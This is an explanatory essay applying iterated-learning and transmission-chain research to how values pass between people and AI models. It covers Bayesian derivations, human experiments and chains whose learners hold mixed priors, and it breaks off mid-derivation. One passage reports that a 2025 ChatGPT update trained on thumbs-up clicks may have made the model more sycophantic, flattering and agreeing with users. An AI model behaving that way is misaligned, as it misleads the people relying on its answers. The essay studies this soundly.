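# Iterated learning and cultural transmission chains as models of the value loop between people and AI

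## How information changes in a chain of learners, and why people and AI models may form one

People ask AI models about work, illness, money and family quarrels, and they remember some of the answers. Developers train the models on text people have written and on people's judgements of the models' answers. If people learn partly from models and models learn from people, whose leanings eventually prevail?

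In the value loop, people's expressed values shape AI models, and the models' output shapes people's values. "Values" here means views about what matters and how one ought to act. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes such a loop for both values and beliefs, and predicts that it will entrench people's existing views and reduce their variety. Research on chains of learners suggests a different risk, that the initial views fade and the leanings of the learners who pass them on take their place. Either outcome would be a problem for anyone trying to build AI that acts in accordance with human values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the difficulty that an AI system's actions may change the values by which people later judge it.

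### From retold stories to iterated learning

The study of such chains began with research on memory. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave a participant a story or picture to study, then asked them to reproduce it from memory. Each later participant studied the previous one's reproduction instead of the original. Bartlett called this the method of serial reproduction. By his later account, the mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested it, with a parlour game called Russian Scandal in mind. Psychologists now call the sequence a transmission chain, in which each learner receives what the previous one produced and produces something for the next.

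Bartlett's *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of his 1932 book *Remembering*, gives a social reason for studying chains of people. A rumour or a decorative design reaches its settled form as many people in turn react to it, so studying one person's memory would miss most of what a group does to the material. Bartlett's list of things that groups rework this way includes "a mode of conduct", which is close to what passes between people and AI in the value loop.

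Linguists arrived at the same design from a different starting point around the turn of the century. Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, presented the iterated learning model, a computer simulation in which artificial agents learn a language from other agents' utterances and then produce utterances for others to learn from. The agents do not evolve biologically and are not rewarded for communicating well, so any change in the language must come from how they learn and reproduce it. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, defines iterated learning more generally as the process in which an individual acquires a behaviour by observing someone who acquired it in the same way.

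Bartlett's participants tried to recall an item. Kirby's agents have the harder task of inferring a system from examples and then using it to produce examples of their own. Learning values is more like this than like remembering a story. People infer values from the conduct they see and the opinions they hear, then apply them to new situations.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, put this into symbols. A learner observes data, *d*, and forms a hypothesis, *h*, about what produced them. A learning algorithm takes the learner from data to hypothesis, and a production algorithm from hypothesis to new data, so the chain runs *d*₀ → *h*₁ → *d*₁ → *h*₂ → *d*₂ → …

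### A worked example

Suppose everyone who gives advice puts either honesty or kindness first. A learner hears only the advice, which is either blunt or tactful, and cannot see which value the adviser puts first. Advisers who put honesty first are blunt eight times in ten, while those who put kindness first are blunt two times in ten.

Before hearing anything, the learner thinks there is a 30% chance that an adviser puts honesty first and a 70% chance that he puts kindness first. This is her prior, her inductive bias written as probabilities. Then she hears one blunt piece of advice. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior probability by the chance of hearing that advice if the hypothesis were true:

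- honesty first: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- kindness first: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

Honesty's share of the total is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. This is her posterior, the probability she assigns to honesty after combining the prior with the data. If the advice had been tactful, the same calculation would have given honesty about 10%.

Suppose the learner then adopts one of the two values, each with the probability her posterior gives it, and advises the next person. On average across the advice they might give, honesty-first advisers pass on honesty about 52% of the time, while kindness-first advisers pass on kindness about 80% of the time. This difference arises because learners find kindness a little easier to believe in, even though nobody in the chain is trying to promote it.

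The amount of advice also matters. If each learner hears three pieces instead of one, honesty survives a handover about 75% of the time and kindness about 89%. The bottleneck is the limit on how much data passes from one learner to the next, and the tighter it is, the more the prior fills in. In Kirby's setting, the bottleneck is the limited sample of a language that a child hears. An irregular form can survive only if learners hear it, whereas a rule survives because learners can extend it to cases they never heard. Morals probably work similarly, so a position with many exceptions would need more examples to get across than a slogan would.

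If a thousand of these chains ran side by side, half starting from honesty and half from kindness, kindness would become the more common value in both halves, because honesty is lost at a handover more often than kindness is. Kindness is then an attractor, meaning a region toward which content drifts when people pass it on repeatedly, whatever it started as. The word is slightly misleading. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) compares an attractor to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy, because it summarises a statistical pattern and doesn't pull content toward it. The individual steps cause the drift, here through the learners' prior and the small amount of advice they hear. Griffiths and Kalish proved how closely the end state follows the prior for learners of a certain kind, and their proof needs its own section.

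### The value loop as a chain

Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe culture as chains in which mental representations cause public productions, which cause further mental representations in other people. The value loop alternates in the same way. A person who holds some value writes an essay, gives advice or rates an answer. A model changes in response to that data and produces answers, which another person reads. The learners are the people and the models; the data are the essays, advice, ratings and answers; the hypothesis is the value or norm that a learner infers from the data. A chain in which human and AI learners take turns is called an alternating chain.

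The mapping requires only that a model have some internal state that the data change and that governs its later output, so it doesn't depend on whether the model "holds" a value in the sense that a person does. Likewise, a model's prior is the leaning its output would show before the data in question arrived. The meaning of "before" depends on which of at least three routes the data take to reach the model.

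The quickest route is the conversation itself. The model's parameters stay fixed, but a user's messages change how it answers next, and some assistants also keep a memory of earlier chats. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study an assistant that keeps revising its estimate of one user's values while its influence shifts those values. The assistant and the user form a chain of two learners, each learning from the other. Here the model's prior includes everything it retained from training, and what it learns from one user spreads only if that user repeats it elsewhere or the developer trains on the conversation.

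In preference training, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred, which affects every user of the next version. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, compares the model to a student who offers several solutions and the people to teachers who pick the best. Each pick is weak evidence about values because it records which answer was preferred but not why. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this change, together with others, may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the annotators who judge answers sometimes hand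 their work to other models, so some judgements that developers believe are human come from AI.

Pretraining text is the slowest and broadest route. A new model learns to predict an enormous body of writing, and some of that writing now comes from earlier models or from people who used them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that errors and biases could compound from one generation of models to the next as outputs enter public data. A single model can draw on several routes at once. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists public internet text and synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and says the mix may include user feedback and data that users have allowed the company to use. Synthetic data link one model directly to another, so the real loop does not always alternate between people and models.

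The loop between people and AI consists of many chains. One person's advice reaches a few friends, but one model is part of a vast number of chains at the same time, so any leaning it has enters all of them. Laboratory chains are much simpler. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) places either a person or an AI agent at each stage of a writing process, and other researchers have built networks in which people and models take turns.

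### What the mapping assumes

Modeling the value loop as a standard transmission chain requires four assumptions. None is quite true, and the later cases relax them one at a time.

A model that learns from ratings can fairly be described as inferring values from behaviour, but the same behaviour can come from different values. A user may prefer an answer because it is kind, because it is short, or because it agrees with her. Großmann argues that human behaviour gives incomplete evidence about the values underneath, and that even a faithful record of preferences would represent those values only in part. A chain can therefore lose a value even if no learner reasons badly.

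Griffiths and Kalish also assume that every learner uses the same learning algorithm and the same production algorithm, but a person and a language model plainly do not. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that information may be lost more easily when it passes between learners with different biases, or that people and models together may preserve information that people alone would have lost. In the example above, a model with a prior in favour of honesty would preserve some of the honesty that the human learners lose, but would also weaken kindness somewhat.

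The chain model also assumes that learners have no other source of information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), summarising earlier work on chains, states that the drift toward what learners already expect is predicted for learners who see only their predecessor's output. People also learn from parents, neighbours and the results of their own actions. Tomašev and colleagues' equations include separate terms for the AI assistant, a person's social circle and feedback from the wider social environment. Models have other sources too. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude toward values set out in a written constitution, which no user in the loop supplied. Such outside evidence, meaning data that reach a learner from somewhere other than the previous learner in the chain, could preserve a value that the chain alone would gradually erode.

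Finally, in a textbook chain, each learner receives whatever the previous one produced. The value loop also has selection steps, where a person or model chooses which outputs to pass on. People publish some answers and delete others, raters choose between candidates, and developers filter their training data. Selection can work against a prior as easily as with it. If people found blunt advice more striking and shared only that, honesty could spread among learners who all began by expecting kindness.

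### When a value changes and when only its wording does

Griffiths and Kalish show that one can follow a chain as a sequence of hypotheses or as a sequence of data. In the value loop, the hypotheses are the values and the data are the words. An observer can directly observe only the words, and can easily mistake a change in words for a change in values, or the reverse.

A model might restate "Tell people the truth, even when it hurts" as "Honesty is a form of respect, including when the message is hard to hear." This changes most of the words but keeps the value roughly intact. Another model might return "Tell people the truth, unless it hurts", which only replaces "even when" with "unless" but reverses the advice in exactly the cases where it mattered. A measure of text overlap would wrongly rate the second version as closer to the original.

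How much difference counts as a change depends partly on the research question. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the example of Little Red Riding Hood, whose villain is a different animal in different versions. Someone studying plots would treat these versions as the same story, but someone asking whether local wildlife shapes folk tales would treat them as different. The same problem arises with values. "Be honest" and "be honest with your friends" give the same guidance in most conversations between friends, but only the first covers strangers. A researcher who wants to know whether a value survived a chain therefore has to say beforehand which differences would count as a change.

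A learner's decisions are usually better evidence of their values than their phrasing is. If a researcher presents a learner with a new case in which honesty conflicts with kindness, the choice is evidence of which value the learner puts first. Someone who has spent months with an AI model may have picked up its vocabulary but kept all their old opinions, or may have changed their mind and still talk as they did before.

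A change of wording can still do harm, because the next learner has only the wording to go on. Suppose the honesty-first adviser writes a blunt letter and asks a model to polish it, and the model makes it tactful. The adviser still puts honesty first. But a reader with the prior from the example, who would have given honesty a 63% chance after reading the blunt letter, now gives it about 10%. She is then far more likely to put kindness first when she gives advice herself.

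## The proof that a chain comes to mirror its learners

Suppose every learner in a chain weighs evidence correctly and starts out thinking there is a 70% chance that an adviser puts kindness before honesty. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, after enough handovers, the chance that a learner puts kindness first will also be 70%, whichever value the chain began with and however much advice each learner hears. The proof applies only to learners who choose what to believe in a particular way, and a small change in how they choose gives a very different result.

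Griffiths and Kalish use the prior in this theorem to summarize everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to arrive at, including evidence from other parts of life and the limits of memory. It need not be a conviction or inborn. They suggest reading it as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting the hypothesis. Someone with a low prior for honesty may have nothing against honest people, but she would need more examples of blunt advice to be convinced that an adviser puts honesty first.

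### From a chain of people to a chain of values

The learners in the earlier example follow the theorem's learning rule, since each adopts a value with its probability under her posterior. Statisticians call this sampling from the posterior. People often choose in proportion to probabilities, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

Griffiths and Kalish also assume that learners know the production rule, so in the example they know how often an honesty-first adviser is blunt.

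One learner's value affects the next learner's value only through the advice that passes between them. Averaging over all the advice that might pass gives the probability that a learner adopts value *i* when her predecessor held value *j*:

P(*i* after *j*) = Σ P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d* | *j*), summed over all possible data *d*

The advice no longer appears, leaving a sequence of values in which each depends only on the one before. This is a Markov chain, a type of process whose long-run behavior is well understood. The main task is to find its stationary distribution, the mix of values that a further handover would leave unchanged.

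### Why the prior is stationary

In this example, 700 of a thousand parallel chains currently put kindness first and 300 put honesty first, the same proportions as in the learners' prior. Advisers are a little clearer than before. Their advice fits the value they put first nine times in ten and misleads otherwise.

The kindness-first advisers give 630 pieces of tactful advice and 70 blunt ones. The honesty-first advisers give 30 tactful pieces and 270 blunt ones. In all, 660 learners hear tactful advice. Using Bayes' rule, each of them assigns a probability of 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%, to the adviser putting kindness first. That is exactly the share of tactful advisers who do put kindness first, so about 630 of these learners adopt kindness. By the same reasoning, about 70 of the 340 learners who hear blunt advice also adopt kindness, so the total number who put kindness first is again 700.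 About 84 chains have switched in each direction between kindness and honesty.

The general proof has the same structure. If hypotheses occur in the proportions given by the prior, the overall chance of data *d* is

P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *j*) P(*j*), summed over all hypotheses *j*

A learner who hears *d* adopts hypothesis *i* with probability P(*d* | *i*) P(*i*) / P(*d*). Multiplying this by the probability of hearing *d* cancels P(*d*) and leaves P(*d* | *i*) P(*i*). For a given *i*, the probabilities P(*d* | *i*) add up to 1, so summing over *d* leaves the prior, P(*i*).

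The errors cancel only because learners expect 70% of advisers to put kindness first, and 70% do. With any other mix of values, the errors would not cancel and would push the mix toward 70%. If only 100 of the thousand advisers put kindness first, learners would still read ambiguous evidence as though 700 did, and too many would adopt kindness. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the data given to the first learner are a single piece of evidence, while the prior has an effect at every handover.

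They also noticed that such a chain is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. Gibbs sampling alternates between redrawing one part of the problem given the rest and redrawing the rest given that part. Learners in the chain do the same when they infer a hypothesis from data and then produce new data from that hypothesis. The theorem therefore lets researchers use the end of a long chain to estimate a learner's prior, a method they have since tried on language models.

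### Whether a chain gets there, and how fast

The theorem requires the chain to be ergodic, so that it converges to its stationary distribution. A chain over a finite set of hypotheses is ergodic if it can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of handovers and does not cycle through them on a fixed schedule.

A chain of values could fail either test. If honesty-first advisers were always blunt and kindness-first advisers always tactful, no learner would mistake one for the other, and each chain would keep its original value forever. If every generation adopted the opposite of its parents' value, one could work out any learner's value by counting the generations. Griffiths and Kalish show that a little error is enough to prevent permanent lock-in, as is some overlap, meaning situations in which both hypotheses lead people to do the same thing.

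When advice misleads one time in ten, a kindness-first adviser's learner adopts kindness with probability 0.880, and an honesty-first adviser's learner adopts it with probability 0.281. A chain therefore switches away from kindness with probability 0.120 and back to it with probability 0.281, so the long-run share of kindness is 0.281 / (0.281 + 0.120) = 0.70.

The speed of convergence depends on the second eigenvalue. With two hypotheses, this is the learner's chance of holding kindness if the adviser holds kindness, minus the chance if the adviser holds honesty: 0.880 − 0.281, or about 0.60. Each handover leaves about 60% of the gap between the chain's current probabilities and the prior. A chain that starts with honesty has a 28% chance of holding kindness after one handover, 45% after two, 65% after five and almost 70% after ten.

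With more evidence, the chain still comes to mirror its learners, but more slowly. If each learner hears three pieces of advice instead of one, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.89, and a chain that started with honesty has only a 49% chance of holding kindness after ten handovers. For the value loop, this speed may matter more than where the chain ends up. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, so a handover from people to a model could preserve a great deal. Ten generations of models is also a long time, and the theorem describes only the long run.

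### Learners who adopt the likeliest value

A learner who is 95% sure that an adviser puts kindness first might reasonably adopt kindness every time, rather than 95% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed learners who always pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, a rule known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. This rule gives each learner the best chance of matching her predecessor, but the outcome of the chain no longer simply mirrors the prior.

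With the same prior and the same 10% rate of misleading advice, tactful advice makes kindness the more likely value, at 95%, and blunt advice makes honesty more likely, at 79%. The learner therefore adopts whichever value the advice suggests, and her prior never changes her choice. Each value passes to the next learner 90% of the time, so in the long run half the chains hold kindness and half hold honesty. A prior of 0.55 or 0.85 would have given the same result.

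If advice misleads 40% of the time, kindness is still more likely than honesty even after blunt advice, at about 61%. Every learner therefore adopts kindness whatever she hears. From the first handover on, all the chains hold it permanently, even though its prior probability is only 70%. This happens once the error rate exceeds 30%, the prior probability of honesty.

Overlap between the two values has a similar effect. Suppose advice misleads only 10% of the time, but in half of all situations a kind person and an honest person would say the same thing. Advice in those situations doesn't show which value the adviser puts first, so the learner relies on her prior and picks kindness. In the long run, about 92% of chains put kindness first, for any prior on kindness between 0.5 and 0.9. Even a chain of learners with a prior of 0.51, who have almost no preference, would look strongly committed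 to kindness.

| What each learner hears | Long-run share of kindness if learners sample | Gap left after each handover if learners sample | Long-run share of kindness if learners pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece of advice, misleading 10% of the time | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Three pieces, each misleading 10% of the time | 70% | 89% | 50% |
| One piece, misleading 40% of the time | 70% | 3% | 100% |
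| One piece, misleading 10% of the time, with the two values agreeing in half of all situations | 70% | 30% | 92% |

This difference between sampling and maximising resolved a conflict between the theorem and earlier simulations of language evolution. In the simulations, the size of the bottleneck largely determined which languages emerged, but the theorem implied that it should not affect the end state at all. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, argued that the theorem assumes learners who sample, and that the bottleneck does affect the end state when learners maximise.

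In one simulation, learners chose among 256 possible languages, each of which put each of four meanings into one of four classes of expression. Four of these languages are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. The prior favoured regularity slightly, making each fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one. Together, the four regular languages had a prior probability of about 2%. When learners saw ten examples and picked the most probable language, the regular languages made up 58% of the long-run distribution. With six examples the figure was 70%, and with three it was 84%.

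Dowman and colleagues concluded that one can't infer the strength of people's biases from the languages they speak. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that, if this analysis is right, the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages. Likewise, if almost everyone at the end of a long chain held some value, that alone would not show that any learner in the chain had more than a slight bias toward it.

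So it matters which rule real learners follow. Griffiths and Kalish mention that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, as a form of MAP estimation. If that interpretation holds for the models in the value loop, training could exaggerate a small leaning even where people's own learning would not.

### Tests with people

Testing the theorem requires a task where researchers already know people's prior, since otherwise they could call any outcome "the prior" after the fact. Psychologists found one in function learning, where a person learns how one quantity depends on another. Earlier experiments had shown that people expect the two to rise together in a straight line. They guess this before they see any data, and they need the least training to learn it.

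In an experiment published in 2007, 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette saw a horizontal bar on a screen and set the height of a vertical bar to match the rule as they understood it. They got feedback on 50 trials and then answered another 50 without it. Those answers became the next person's training data, though the participants didn't know this. There were 32 chains of nine people, with eight chains starting from each of four patterns: the expected rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs of numbers.

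By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on the rising line. Eight of those had started there. Of the other 24 chains, some of which started from pure noise, 20 reached the rising line, three settled on the falling line, and one did not settle. These exceptions are consistent with the theorem, which predicts a distribution over outcomes rather than a single outcome. But 32 chains are too few to show that the falling line appears exactly as often as the theorem predicts from people's prior.

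Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, studied a bias that is much harder to see in one person. They showed 30 students six unfamiliar objects, ten times each, and each time named the object with one of its two made-up words. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, they reproduced the proportions they had heard. For instance, a word used for an object three times in training was chosen an average of 3.6 times at test, and one used four times was chosen 4.7 times. Only six of the 30 students settled on a single word for each object.

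The researchers then ran the same task in ten chains of five people. By the fourth person, every object in every chain had exactly one name.

To check that the method itself does not remove variety, Reali and Griffiths ran another ten chains with coin flips in place of words. The first person in each chain saw a coin land nine times on one side and once on the other, then predicted ten more flips. People presumably expected a fair coin, and nine of the ten chains moved toward an even split. In the tenth, the first participant predicted ten tails after seeing nine, and later participants kept predicting extreme results.

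The fitted model helps explain how a bias that is barely detectable in one learner can become overwhelming after four. In the word task, the best-fitting prior strongly favoured one word per object but carried only about a twentieth of the weight of a single observation. A learner with this prior who hears a word three times in ten will, on average, estimate its frequency at 30.1%. Her actual choices vary around that estimate, however, and this chance variation, more than the prior, eventually leads some learner not to use the rarer word at all. Because the prior favours one word per object, the next learner has no reason to expect the missing word and will almost never bring it back.

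This suggests one way a chain could lose moral variety. If one person gives honest advice three times in ten and kind advice the rest of the time, the people a few handovers later may give only honest advice or only kind advice. Both values would survive across many separate chains, but no single chain would still contain the mixture.

In the word experiment, a model of learners who sample gave the next person's actual answer a probability of 0.41, against 0.30 for a model of learners who maximise. This supports the theorem's assumption that learners sample, for this task, though Reali and Griffiths note that they did not test an intermediate rule, under which people favour the most likely hypothesis without always choosing it.

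### Learning from several teachers

Few people learn their values from only one person. Griffiths and Kalish extended their theorem to very large populations, where the proportion of people holding each hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, but each learner still learns from a single randomly chosen member of the population.

In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009), each example could come from a different member of the previous generation. Learners chose between two languages by sampling from their posteriors, as the theorem requires. Their prior gave one language a probability of 60%, and speakers made errors 5% of the time. With one teacher, 60% of the population ended up speaking the favoured language, as expected. With three examples from separately chosen teachers, 98% ended up speaking it when the two languages started out equally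 common. A prior of 51% produced almost the same result.

This happens because Smith's learners must settle on one language even when their teachers spoke two. A learner who hears two examples of one language and one of the other assumes that a single speaker produced all three and made a mistake. Under that assumption, with a 5% error rate, the language with two examples is 19 times as likely as the other, even though it has only twice as many examples. Learners therefore adopt the majority language more often than its size warrants, and the majority grows with each generation.

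The starting point then matters again. With a 60% prior and three examples, the favoured language takes over only if at least about 45% of the population speaks it at the start. Below that, the other language takes over, even though every learner finds it less plausible. This is much closer to the entrenchment that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* predicts than to the forgetting the theorem describes. More evidence strengthens this dependence on the starting point, whereas in a chain of maximising learners it usually weakens the exaggeration.

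Smith's learners assume, rather naively, that their teachers all agree. Smith suggests that the original theorem might hold again for learners who allowed for disagreement. People often know that their advisers differ, but someone who asks "what do people here think is right?" and expects a single answer may reason much as these learners do.

In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) found that several teachers can also have the opposite effect. They taught 150 people a small artificial language in which either of two endings, *fip* or *tay*, could mark the plural. At first each noun took one ending twice as often as the other. Ten chains had one person per generation. Ten others had two, and the experimenters pooled each pair's answers to train the next pair.

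In single-person chains, each noun soon acquired its own predictable ending, but this happened more slowly in two-person chains. One learner might happen to overuse *fip* with "cow" while the other overused it with "pig", and pooling their answers partly hid both habits from the next pair. In the accompanying simulations, larger groups slowed the process further, even when each learner had a much stronger bias toward regularity. A strong bias shared by every learner could therefore have little effect on the group's language for a long time.

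The two results differ because the learners infer different things. Smith's earlier learners had to decide which of two languages was correct, while those of Smith and colleagues estimated how often people use each form. Values can be learned either way. A learner who asks which value is right will tend to amplify the majority, and one who asks how often people put honesty first will tend to preserve the mixture. It would be useful to know which question people are asking when they take moral advice, or which one better describes a model's training.

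### How far the evidence reaches into morals

Most of these experiments concern words, lines and coins, but some come closer to social life. Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, showed more than 1,200 people partly hidden networks, such as the friendships in a school class, and asked them to fill in the missing links. Each person's answers were used to make the next person's puzzle. The inferred priors included an expectation that two friends of the same person would be friends with each other. Bravo-Hermsdorff also points out that it is hard to know when such a chain has run for long enough, because the number of handovers needed depends on the prior that the experimenter is trying to discover.

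*Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) provides the closest human evidence on moral rules. It shows how a group that at first regards an action as merely inadvisable can, over generations, come to regard it as forbidden and deserving of punishment. The theorem would predict this drift if people who learn that others avoid an action more naturally explain this by a prohibition than by practical advice. Such a change would be serious in the value loop, because a model's cautious suggestion could become a rule as people repeated it, without anyone having argued for the rule.

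Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, studied norms for sharing. Pairs of people chose spaces in a virtual car park, where picking the same space was expensive and picking different spaces of the same colour earned a discount. The researchers taught three elaborate strategies that earlier pairs had invented to 1,348 new participants. In one strategy, the partners took turns getting the cheaper space.

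When both partners had learned the same strategy and could chat halfway through, 59% of pairs ended up using an inherited strategy. When they had learned different strategies and could chat, 52% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Without the chat, the figures fell to 24% for pairs with the same strategy and 11% for pairs with different ones. Many of the pairs who did well despite having different strategies and no chat had lost the fairness of the inherited strategies and improvised a simpler rule, in which one person always got the better deal.

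This experiment covers only one step of inheritance, so it can't show where a long chain would end. It also points to a cause of change that the theorem leaves out. Participants had to show that they had learned their strategy before they could start, so poor learning can't explain most of the loss. Most of it came from trying to coordinate with someone who had different expectations, and talking largely prevented it. This is mildly encouraging for people who discuss values with an AI model at length, but less so for people who only get a single answer from it.

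Even a much longer experiment on morals would have the problem that people start with different priors. In *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) had people choose repeatedly which of two words was more relevant to morality. The words came from five groups: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The 52 conservatives in the sample chose purity words 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the 131 liberals, who favoured words about fairness and harm.

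Hsu and colleagues did not pass any participant's choices on to another, so their experiment measures people's leanings but not how transmission would affect them. But a chain that ran through both groups would have no single prior to converge to, and the original theorem could not predict where it would end up.

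## Chains whose learners have different biases

*When extremists win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) showed that a chain of learners with different priors often settles away from the average of those priors. In its simulations, and in chains assembled from real people's answers, the learners who were hardest to persuade had a disproportionately large influence on the outcome. People and AI models probably have different priors too, so the end point of a chain that alternates between them may depend mainly on which is easier to persuade.

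### Why stubborn learners have more influence

In the researchers' first simulation, speakers of an artificial language may or may not follow a grammatical rule. Each learner receives ten sentences, estimates how often speakers follow the rule, and produces ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners have a weak bias toward the rule and initially expect 67% of sentences to follow it. The other half have a strong bias against it and initially expect only 9% to follow it, so the average initial expectation is 38%.

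Chains with only one kind of learner ended at 67% or 9%, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts. Mixed chains settled at 27%, well below the average of those two values.

This happens because the weak prior has the same effect as three sentences heard earlier, and the strong prior the same effect as eleven. A weakly biased learner who hears ten new sentences therefore takes 10/13 of her estimate, or 77%, from them, while a strongly biased learner takes 10/21, or 48%. This share is called the weight on received data.

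In the mixed chains, the weakly biased learners followed the rule 36% of the time, down from the 67% they would have reached among themselves. The strongly biased learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%. Weakly biased learners are easily influenced, so when one learns from someone with a strong bias, she repeats much of that bias in her own sentences and passes it to the next person, who may never have met anyone who holds it.

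A small minority of biased learners can have a large effect on a chain. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no bias for or against the rule, and 5% had a very strong bias toward it. The average prior expectation was about 52%, but the chains reached almost 80%. When learners always picked the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, nearly everyone followed the rule by the hundredth learner. Dowman and colleagues had shown that a chain can greatly exaggerate a slight bias that every learner shares, whereas most learners in this simulation had no bias.

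### Counting the same evidence twice

Learners can also differ in how much they trust one another. Navarro and colleagues imagined twelve jurors who take a straw poll by passing around a notepad, on which each juror can see the previous juror's vote. Some jurors, called goats, ignore that vote and vote for the plaintiff with a probability of 40%. The others, called sheep, initially favor the plaintiff with a probability of 60% but treat the previous vote as 90% reliable. In a jury with equal numbers of each, the long-run chance of a vote for the plaintiff is 43%, close to the 40% for goats alone.

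In a jury made up entirely of sheep, votes for the plaintiff rise to 67%, although every juror started at 60%. The sheep count the trial twice, once directly and again through the previous juror's vote, which adds no new evidence because that juror watched the same trial. Most of these juries vote as a block, usually for the plaintiff, so the group is overconfident even though each juror has too little confidence in her own judgement.

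People could make this mistake with an AI model. Suppose a woman has picked up a view about honesty from books and newspapers, and then asks a model trained on many of the same texts about it. If she treats its agreement as an independent second opinion, she will become more confident than the evidence warrants. Asking a second model trained on similar text would make her even more overconfident.

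### When different biases balance

Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, had earlier simulated groups of learners with different priors who sampled from their posteriors. The outcome was just the average of what each kind of learner would have produced alone. Navarro and colleagues suggest this happened because the priors, though different, were equally strong, so no learner was easier to influence than another.

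They then ran chains in which each learner had a different bias, and varied which learners were most confident. The average position shifted only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and most of them were on the same side. When there were confident extremists on both sides, the average did not change. The range of views narrowed in every case, though. Several AI models with opposite leanings might therefore make people more alike without changing a society's average values. If the most widely used models all leaned the same way, their biases would not cancel out.

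A mixed chain can also distort one bias and leave another almost intact. In one simulation, learners sorted eight items into two categories. Some had a much stronger tendency than others to group similar items together, and they also differed in how strongly they favoured one large category and one small one. Mixing the learners barely changed how well the categories grouped similar items on average, but it almost erased the differences in category size, so that everyone produced similarly lopsided categories. The researchers write that they could not have guessed this beforehand. Guessing which parts of a moral outlook would survive a chain of people and models would be at least as hard.

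### Americans, Australians and an election

To test the idea with people, Navarro and colleagues needed two groups with clearly different priors. Before the 2016 Australian election, they asked 80 Americans and Australians how likely each of four men was to be prime minister after it. Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten led the two main parties, while John Howard of Australia and Gordon Brown of Britain were retired prime ministers who were not candidates. The Australians put 82% on Turnbull and Shorten together, while the Americans gave each name between 21% and 29%.

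Another 320 people, 196 Americans and 124 Australians, imagined that a friend in a bar had recommended one of the four names. The friend followed Australian politics closely but had had several alcoholic drinks, so participants had a reason to take the advice and a reason to dismiss it. About 60% of the Americans took the advice. The Australians tended to choose Turnbull whatever the friend said, and Turnbull received 58% of their answers.

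The researchers assembled the chains after the experiment, in which no participant saw another's answer. They started with the name one person gave, randomly picked someone who had received that name as advice, took that person's answer, and repeated the process. This is a fair substitute for a live chain as long as each answer depends only on the advice. It also let them mix the two nationalities in any proportion.

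Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up between 10% and 20% of a chain. In all-American chains, 42% of answers were Brown and 30% were Turnbull. In chains that were 90% Australian, the Americans chose Turnbull 47% of the time and Brown 24%. The Australians' answers varied much less with the mixture.

The result fits the simulations, but a chain may not directly reflect its learners' priors. Brown got 42% in the all-American chains, but only 23% when the researchers asked Americans for probabilities. The higher figure may reflect name recognition, or a habit of picking the most likely answer rather than sampling.

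The question also had a factual answer, and the Americans were sensible to defer, because their answers in mixed chains were better informed than they would have been among themselves. But the Australians had influence because they refused to change their answers, and people may do that for reasons other than knowledge. Navarro and colleagues observe that a strong bias is more useful than a weak one to someone who wants cultural influence rather than accuracy.

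### A person and a model taking turns

The same mechanism gives a short formula for an alternating chain. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, analysed learners whose priors and data both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. On average, such a learner's new position is

new position = *w* × what she received + (1 − *w*) × her prior mean

Here *w* is the weight a learner gives to the data she receives. It equals *m* / (*m* + *k*), where *m* is the number of pieces of data she receives and *k* is the number of pieces her prior is worth. If her prior is worth one piece and she receives nine, *w* is 0.9.

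What follows is an original illustration with invented numbers. Put a value on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means always putting kindness first and 100 means always putting honesty first. People's prior mean is 30 and the model's is 70. Write *w*H for the weight people put on what the model tells them, and *w*M for the weight the model puts on what people tell it. Then

model = *w*M × person + (1 − *w*M) × 70

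person = *w*H × model + (1 − *w*H) × 30

When the chain has settled, another cycle leaves both positions unchanged. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving gives

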